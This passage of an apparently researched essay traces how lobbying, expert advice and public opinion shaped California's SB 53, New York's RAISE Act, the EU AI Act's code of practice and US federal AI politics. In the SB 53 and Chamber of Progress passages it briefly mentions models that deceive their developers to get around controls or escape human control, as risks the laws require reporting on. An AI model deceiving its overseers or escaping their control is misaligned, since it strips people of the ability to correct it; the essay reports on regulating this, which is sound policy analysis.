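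The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, reported that technology lobbyists had complained to Wiener about early versions of the bill before these changes. Its reporter wrote that the bill went from an early warning system to "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". That is mostly right about incident reports but overstated for the law as a whole. Even if nobody has been hurt, developers must still report a model that deceives them outside a test to get around their controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

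The experts' advice could be used to defend some of the cuts. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a "tightly defined set of harms", although they also wrote that reports of near misses are useful in other industries. Similarly, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) pointed to a federal law that protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase, which narrows the protection, since the July draft had required only a reasonable belief that there was a catastrophic risk.

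Industry lost on some points. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected to counting a model's escape from human control as a catastrophic risk and to requiring reports on each new model. Both provisions stayed in the law, although the reports became less detailed. By 9 September, 48 organisations had registered support for the bill, including unions, children's advocates, AI safety groups and the University of California. Eight trade associations and business groups had registered opposition, and no frontier AI developer was on either list. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7, and the Senate approved the final text 29–8.

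### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member with a master's degree in machine learning, wrote the RAISE Act, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. Bores told the news site Transformer that he sent the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and that some replied with substantial comments. Others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, sent no comments and later spent money trying to defeat it (Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*).

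The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can negotiate "chapter amendments" in private as a condition of signing. Opponents therefore had six months to lobby one person, Governor Hochul. They included trade groups and the AI Alliance, whose members are companies and universities. The American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, bought advertisements that gave viewers a form letter to send to Hochul.

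In polls, 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour. Hochul signed it on 19 December, but Bores and Gounardes had to introduce an amendment in January that replaced much of it. Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026 (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *The new frontier*).

| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | After the 2026 amendment | Result |
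|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Report every theft | Report only if someone dies or is injured | Lost |
| Models with an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban | Lost |
| Coverage | Training costs above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Narrowed |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Cut by 90% |
| Start date | March 2026 | January 2027 | Delayed |
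| Published safety plan | Required, with reasonable protections described in detail | Required, largely in California's words | Survived, weaker |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Survived, stricter |
| Catastrophic risk | 100 casualties; no mention of loss of control | 50 casualties; loss of control included | Widened |

The last two rows come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. They are a reason to doubt that the amendment only weakened the act, because New York gained California's wider definition of catastrophic risk along with its weaker duties. New York also kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's 15 days, but that deadline is less useful when the state learns of stolen weights only after someone has been hurt.

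An early version of the RAISE Act also required audits and protected whistleblowers. CSIS found neither provision in the final text, and the San Francisco Public Press does not list them among what the amendment cut, so they were probably removed before June.

The change in coverage exempts companies that train large models before they sell anything. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. The original act would have covered the company if it had spent $100 million on training, but the revenue test exempts it until it has large sales. SB 53 has a smaller gap because it applies some lighter duties, including incident reports, to any developer above the computing threshold.

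### Who took which side, and what they spent

The table uses positions compiled by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation that itself supported SB 53.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | No formal position |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal position | No formal position |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group |
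| Meta | Opposed | No formal position | Opposed through three affiliated groups |

Companies without a formal position still tried to change the bills. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to align California's rules with federal and international ones, and SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard if the state accepts that standard as equivalent. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, publicly criticised the RAISE Act. On the other side, Economic Security California Action and the safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53.

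Official spending figures for individual bills are rare. The San Francisco Public Press found in California's lobbying records that Anthropic spent $200,000 on SB 53, which it endorsed, though that figure may include work on other bills. Accounts of SB 1047 name its opponents but don't report how much they spent on it.

In New York, state records show that the American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, which also covered its other work in the state. Transformer reports that the group also spent more than $100,000 on online advertising from June, including almost $60,000 on Google advertisements that users saw over six million times. These sums are small for companies with billions in revenue, so the total spent on either bill was probably much larger. The figures exclude a super PAC's campaign against Bores's run for Congress.

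### Explaining the changes

Industry money did not stop SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which fits the view that spending rarely decides the outcome. Newsom and Hochul both gained from signing a law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states when he signed it. In January 2026 he boasted that New York had adopted California's approach. Public support may explain why Hochul didn't veto the RAISE Act, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also had public support according to its sponsors.

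**The ban on dangerous releases and the shutdown rule.** Companies' objections and the governors' own interests would both lead to the same result here, because a governor with so many AI companies in his state would know they might leave even if no lobbyist told him. CSIS found the same pattern across the states it studied, where the strictest proposals failed and those close to what leading companies already did became law.

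Expert support was not enough to keep audits in SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues called outside assessment essential, and the Assembly committee cited them when it added audits to the bill. But people who commented on the draft report had also warned that the field was immature and had few standards, so companies had a technical argument against audits as well as an interest in avoiding them. Industry opposition doesn't always defeat such requirements. Illinois legislators kept mandatory outside evaluations in SB 315, a similar bill they approved in 2026.

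**Reporting before harm.** New York is the clearest case against the view that technical information brings influence. Gounardes had seen the gap in California's rule on stolen weights and wrote the RAISE Act to avoid it, so the sponsors had the expertise, and they also had public support. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and "we could not get them to see our point of view". Her office may have wanted consistent rules for their own sake, or because the industry did. Either way, opponents did not need to win the technical argument again in Albany. Twelve lines copied from California's law were enough to weaken the reporting rule, so whoever changed those lines in Sacramento also changed New York's law.

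The provisions on coverage, whistleblowers and penalties look most like the narrow, little-noticed kind that lobbying money can influence. Of these, the revenue test has the clearest origin. The Assembly committee chose $100 million partly because Anthropic had used that figure in its own proposal. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against general measures of company size, although they accepted that a revenue test could protect startups. Anthropic's proposal doesn't explain the later increase to $500 million, and it isn't clear who raised the figure.

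People on both sides of the bill also helped Hochul raise campaign money. According to *New York Times* reports cited by the San Francisco Public Press, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October 2025 that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Hochul raised money in San Francisco with the help of the investor Ron Conway, a backer of the super PAC opposing Bores, and the president of Tech:NYC, a trade group that had lobbied against the bill. Both sides gave her a reason to listen, and she may have accommodated one by signing the bill and the other with the amendment.

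The documents that could settle much of this are private. Wiener did not answer the San Francisco Public Press's request for his correspondence with industry, and the legislature refused to release it under an exemption for lawmakers' letters. Hochul's negotiations over the amendment were also confidential. The main evidence that lobbying caused the cuts in California is therefore that the cuts came after the lobbying, which would also be true if Newsom's staff had asked for them independently.

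## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union adopted binding rules for general-purpose AI models in 2024, a year before California passed SB 53. Some of the negotiators' internal papers are now public, as are position papers from companies and campaigners, so we can see more of the bargaining than in Sacramento or Albany. The Act is a good test of whether technical information brings influence, because officials were regulating a technology that changed greatly while they wrote, and a few companies knew the most about it. If officials defer to those who know more, those companies should have got most of what they wanted.

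### What organisations told the Commission in 2020

The European Commission asked the public about AI rules between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses. They left out private citizens, organisations from outside the EU and anyone who had not identified themselves. Respondents had rated, from 1 to 5, how much six possible harms from AI worried them and how important they considered six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

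| Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and their associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

The gap between businesses and the rest was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry. Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as those other businesses wanted.

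These figures measure what organisations said they wanted, and the study did not examine whether they got it. The businesses' score of 4.18 may overstate their support for regulation, because a company loses nothing by ticking "important" on a questionnaire. Tallberg and colleagues point out that business leaders who call for regulation in public usually ask for looser, more voluntary rules when they lobby. The questions they analysed did not mention general-purpose models, which became the most disputed part of the law.

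### From an exemption to rules for every model

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. A model with no particular use fell outside this scheme. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the drafts, notes that model developers only had to cooperate with the companies that built products on their models. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, wanted to explicitly exclude general-purpose systems.

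The Future of Life Institute campaigned early against the exemption. In March 2022, its president, Max Tegmark, told a parliamentary hearing that these systems should have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). Two months later, the institute published article-by-article recommendations in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). France, which by then held the Council presidency, added a new section on general-purpose systems to the Council's draft. A Politico report, as summarised by NEWS.am, credited the institute with influencing some of the Act's most controversial parts and described Google and Microsoft as being on the losing side.

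The companies lost despite their access to officials and MEPs. OpenAI staff told Commission officials at a meeting in June 2022 that they feared officials would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. The Verge Today's *Openai lobbied eu ai act artificial intelligence regulations* describes the record of the meeting, which Time magazine obtained. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted at least 565 meetings about the Act between MEPs and business interests, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Google, Facebook and Microsoft each spent more than €5 million a year on lobbying the EU, according to Wang (2025), *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*. Lobbyists declare such totals in the EU's transparency register,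 which does not break them down by individual law, so nobody outside the companies knows how much went on the AI Act.

In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council settled on a fairly mild position. It extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later Commission decision, and developers could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. By the time the Parliament voted on its position in June 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) traces the debate about specific rules to ChatGPT's popularity.

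Experts also advised MEPs against an exemption. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports on a policy brief written by researchers from several institutes and signed by 57 others. The Parliament's text required every developer of a foundation model (its term for general-purpose models) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to involve independent experts. Developers of generative models also had to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

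Wang, who followed the drafts from 2022 to 2023, finds that company lobbying peaked in the first half of 2023, when the text was also at its strictest. The lobbying may still have had an effect, since companies lobby hardest when the threat is greatest. But the timing suggests that public attention did more than the companies' knowledge to decide whether these models would face rules at all. This stage fits Stevens's argument that pressure in Brussels works best while officials are choosing priorities.

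### Who proposed the compute threshold

Neither the Council nor the Parliament began the final negotiations with a threshold based on computing power. The idea came from researchers and advocacy groups, and it is hard to credit any one of them. RCG, a Spanish-language group that studies global catastrophic risks, wrote a position paper for the negotiations proposing a threshold of 10^24 operations, which only seven existing models exceeded. A July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which OpenAI also published on its website, gave 10^26 as an example of a simple rule. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Centre for the Governance of AI with the original suggestion, but the paper it cites is a study of trends in computing power.

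The plan to put heavier duties on the most capable models also has an outside precedent. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint by the think tank The Future Society for regulating general-purpose AI in tiers, came out on 27 September. On 17 October Spain, which then held the Council presidency, sent the other governments its own tiered plan in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). Spain credited "researchers" with the idea of using training compute as a stand-in for capability, because there were no tools yet to measure capability directly. Spain gave no number for the threshold, saying only that it should cover the most advanced models that developers would release in 2024 and 2025.

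Negotiators settled the compute threshold within weeks. Spain's draft of 28 November, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), proposed 10^26, and the December deal set it at 10^25. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, write that this was reportedly a compromise between the 10^24 and 10^26 that the Parliament and the Commission wanted. Their source is a podcast, so this is not well established, though the figures fit the proposals then in circulation. It therefore seems that outside experts supplied the measure and negotiators bargained over the number.

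The choice between a threshold of 10^25 and 10^26 operations greatly affects how many models the Act covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, with wide ranges for both. The number the Act covers will differ from these counts, partly because a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reported that in July 2024 one model available in the EU was officially above 10^25, and a few more were above it by outside estimates.

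### The push for self-regulation

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy refused to support Spain's approach, Agence Europe reported in *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. They wanted codes of conduct instead of rules, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a local company to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

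ControlAI, an AI safety group, responded with a public campaign in November and December against exempting the most powerful models. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemptions among its achievements. Avaaz told supporters in *Human rights in the AI Act* that companies wanted to use a voluntary code to hide the problems. These campaigns may have made the three governments less comfortable. But Spain and the Parliament had opposed an exemption before ControlAI's campaign began, and the Parliament had to agree to any text, so a complete exemption was unlikely anyway.

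Negotiators provisionally settled the issue in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the result was close to a Commission proposal that lay between Spain's tiers and the three governments' codes. Developers would have binding duties and could show compliance by following a code of practice.

Google had sent its own view of the tiered plan in October, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). The paper uses the same terms as Spain's note, so readers can compare what Google asked for with each version of the text.

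| Subject | Spain's plan, 17 October | Google's request | Spain's draft, 28 November | Deal, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All, with more duties for the most capable | Only systems in high-risk uses | All, with more duties for those with systemic risk | As in November |
| Compute threshold | Yes, without a number | None; test performance instead | 10^26 | 10^25, though tests can also count |
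| Systems with many users | A separate tier | Drop the tier | 10,000 business users bring a model into the top tier | One factor for the Commission to weigh |
| Testing by outsiders | Regular, by vetted testers | No general requirement | Not among the duties | Not among the duties |
| Independent audits | Regular | Self-assessment, with regulators able to check | Not among the duties | Not among the duties |
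| Detailed rules | Voluntary code that developers write | Code that the Commission writes with industry and experts | Code, or other proof of compliance | As in November |

Google lost on who would be covered and on the compute threshold. It got what it wanted on outside testing and audits, which disappeared from the developers' duties within six weeks. Those clauses determine how much an outsider can find out about a model. But the three governments were pushing for lighter duties in the same weeks, and Spain needed them to vote for the text or at least not oppose it. The table shows that the text moved closer to what Google wanted, but not that Google's paper caused any of the change.

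Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University comes closest to matching lobby papers with the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. He compared successive drafts with companies' position papers and records of their lobbying meetings. He concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha succeeded in changing the text where the American companies had failed, because they could lobby through their own governments, officials found their technical information more credible, and they appealed to Europe's wish for technology of its own. If he is right, the source of the information mattered more than the amount, since the American companies knew as much about large models as Mistral did. The experiments in American legislatures, where a caucus staffer's briefings seemed to work and a lobbyist's did not, also suggest that the source matters.

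Wang's method can't separate the effect of the companies' arguments from that of the governments' own interests, though. President Macron had reasons to protect a promising French company whether or not it sent him a paper. Wang also calls the December deal a major retreat, which is true only relative to the Parliament's text of June 2023. The deal went well beyond the Commission's original proposal, which had no specific duties for these models. By Dür and colleagues' measure, which starts from the policy without a new law, the developers lost.

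### How independent experts wrote the code

The Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It leaves most of the details to the code of practice, so whoever drafted the code had a lot of influence over what the law would require in practice.

Spain's October plan would have had the developers themselves do the drafting, on the grounds that knowledge of the risks and of ways to deal with them was "still evolving". This reasoning closely matches the information view. The AI Office, the new Commission body that enforces these rules, instead appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former MEP Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lead author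 of the July 2023 paper that had suggested 10^26. Rishi Bommasani, another vice-chair, also led the writing of California's report on frontier AI.

About 1,000 participants commented, including developers, universities, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

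The list of risks that every such developer must assess became shorter during drafting. The March draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a separate list of risks to consider, and civil society groups objected. The final mandatory list has four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A shorter list suited developers, but safety researchers might also have preferred to concentrate on the gravest dangers, so the change alone doesn't show who asked for it.

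By contrast, the experts restored outside testing, which negotiators had dropped from the Act's duties in 2023. Under the code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. These exceptions leave developers some room, but the restored requirement is the strongest evidence in the Act's history that expertise can change a rule. It survived in Brussels, where experts without a company behind them wrote the text, whereas California legislators removed audits after experts had recommended outside assessment.

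Most of the large developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to prove in other ways that it complies with the Act, so even developers that dislike the code have a good reason to sign.

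### Was the companies' access justified?

Critics think that companies had far too much access throughout. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) accuses the largest technology companies of a covert campaign to weaken the Act. The organisation later objected that developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the code, while most other participants could only submit comments and attend large online meetings. The criticism has force even if nothing improper happened in those workshops, because people who weren't there could not correct a misleading claim about what a test costs or how long it takes.

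The counterargument is that officials needed the companies' technical knowledge. Only a few organisations had trained a model of this size, and no one else could tell the chairs which tests were feasible. Google made a version of this argument in 2023, when it wrote that testing standards did not yet exist and that developing them would take close cooperation between experts, developers and regulators.

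Google's paper illustrates how useful such information can be and why officials should not rely on it alone. It correctly objected that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models, because a small, efficient model can be more dangerous than a larger one. Google proposed regulating by performance tests instead, but admitted that these were not yet established. If officials had accepted this proposal in full, they would have had no workable way to decide which models the law covered. Under the final text, the compute threshold applies automatically, and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on its capabilities. Officials could separate the sound objection from the conclusion that suited Google because other researchers had given them a different proposal to compare it with.

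This is a reason to keep the companies' access but make their claims easier to check. If developers wrote down the technical claims they make in private workshops, and the AI Office published them with trade secrets removed, universities and safety groups could challenge them.

### The delay of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its "Digital Omnibus", a package that included a proposal to simplify the AI Act. The Council and the Parliament then took positions that set fixed new dates for the high-risk rules (Lewis Silkin, *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (Skadden, *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported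 the Council's final approval on 29 June.

The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI inside products such as lifts and toys will apply from 2 August 2028, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Pressure Builds over Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports. The law also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material and tools that make fake nude images of people. According to the podcast Diritto al Digitale, Germany pressed hard to reduce the overlap between the Act and the rules for industrial machinery, and got a compromise that spares many machinery makers from duplicate duties.

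Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only give Brussels more time. Raposo believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay leaves those demands in place. But a company that would have had to comply in August 2026 does benefit from 16 months without the cost of compliance.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable. Developers' duties had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The different treatment probably has several causes. Manufacturers that use AI are numerous and have government support, while most frontier developers are American. Most of the large developers had also already signed the code, so they had less to gain from a delay, and by 2026 the general-purpose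 rules were the status quo.

The next changes may attract less attention. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI* explains. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, and the Act has no formula for when it should. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. Based on the 2025 forecast, that would remove about half of the models above the current threshold from the automatic category by the end of 2028.

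## US federal AI policy, election money and public opposition

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Since 2025 the main fight in Washington has been over whether California, New York and other states may keep their own. Companies have spent heavily on this fight and most voters have formed an opinion of AI, so it tests both the money view and the attention view.

### What the industry spends on lobbying

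Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Fourth-quarter spending was a record $37.2 million, 38% more than a year earlier. Because disclosure reports don't split payments by issue, any total for AI is an estimate.

The AI developers' own spending is smaller but growing fast. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% in a year, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, though that figure covers its federal lobbying on all issues, not only AI.

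Some of this growth is probably defensive. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies set a lobbying record of $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

### Attempts to override the states

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The 2004 tax holiday, which became law, was also a clause in a larger bill.

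This time the proposal drew public attention. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected because the clause would have taken away their powers. The industry was also divided, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost.

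By November Republicans were circulating new wording to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but dropped it in early December after members of both parties objected.

On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Two weaker moves followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI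 laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the commission can override a state law without Congress.

The pressure may still have had an effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, legislators replaced it with a lighter law based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had misgivings about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a move away from the act that had already begun.

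The record in Congress fits the view that spending rarely decides the outcome. The industry spent more than ever in 2025, yet the status quo, in which states may write their own rules, survived twice. The record also shows the limits of the view that money is effective at winning narrow provisions. Putting a clause in a large bill helps only if people with votes or allies in Congress don't notice it. State officials probably did more than public attention to preserve the status quo, because few voters had heard of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

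### Two networks of super PACs

Cryptocurrency gave AI investors a more encouraging example. Crypto super PACs spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, and in July 2025 Congress passed the law the industry favoured on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. The next month Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

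A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

Published totals differ because some count money raised and others money spent. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate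 seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That is less than companies spent on AI lobbying in 2025.

Headlines after the election often gave a figure of $250 million for "crypto and AI". More than two thirds of that, $170.5 million, was crypto money, according to White (2026) in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*.

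### The New York primary

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. The Public First network spent roughly $13 million to support him (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). A super PAC that works mainly on AI regulation, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, brought the total for Bores to about $18 million, according to City & State (2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

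Bores lost even though he had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. However, Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat* reports that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide. Together with the $8 million against Bores, that makes about $18 million, so the two sides had roughly equal funding. Lasher was also the favourite and the retiring member's chosen successor.

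Allies of Bores think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future joined the race (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that the crypto industry's methods don't work for AI. The attacks plausibly helped Bores, but millions of dollars of advertising in his favour would also have raised his poll numbers.

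The result hardly mattered for policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on building data centres, so a supporter of AI regulation would take the seat whichever of the two won. In an interview for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress suggested that super PACs also spend to show other politicians what will happen to them if they take a side.

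If the warning works, it keeps legislators from introducing some bills, and no one has counted those. It did not deter every legislator. A month after the primary, Republican and Democratic members of the House introduced a bill that would require frontier developers to undergo independent audits.

### Safe seats and close races

Both networks did far better in the other primaries. A tally on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website shows that of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. All of Public First's candidates had won except Bores. But AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, as Kovacevich pointed out, and incumbents nearly always win, so these results are almost no evidence that the money worked.

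The networks mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge compared federal spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The groups had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the election on 3 November. The side that crypto or AI super PACs had supported lost nine of them. The two industries put $74.7 million on losing sides in these races, but most of it was crypto money, including more than $64 million in Ohio's Senate race. AI groups were active in nine of the 12:

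| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Marques (Republican), in the primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
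| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, then $612,000 against her from another group | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | $977,000 for Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

Seven of the eight Republicans lost and the only Democrat won, which suggests that party explains more than AI money does. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans that night, including those in South Carolina, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and NBC projected at least 258 House seats for them, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). A swing of that size would have beaten most Republicans in close races regardless of who paid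 for their ads. Several of the sums are also small for a Senate race. The table therefore can't show that AI money has no effect on elections, but it does show that the money didn't overcome a swing against the party.

South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent more than on any other competitive race, comes closest to a real test. Stan puts the spending there at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so the support may have lost Graham votes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

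### Votes on data centres

On the same day, voters rejected data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. The measures covered ten states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported, and the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

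This is the clearest AI case of public attention deciding policy. Opponents probably chose places where they expected to win, but that can hardly account for 40 results out of 41. Voters decided directly, without going through a committee chair or governor. Nobody had to explain the problem to them, because people can see a data centre and worry about their electricity bills. The unwanted telemarketing calls that led to the Do Not Call list were similarly easy to understand.

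But the measures restrict where companies may build, not what developers must test or report. A majority can also dislike AI without considering it a top concern. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue.

Data centres have also begun to divide the parties in Congress. *Newsweek* scored every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and on data centres Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). If frontier AI rules become part of that dispute, finding 60 Senate votes for them will be harder.

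### The compute reporting rule

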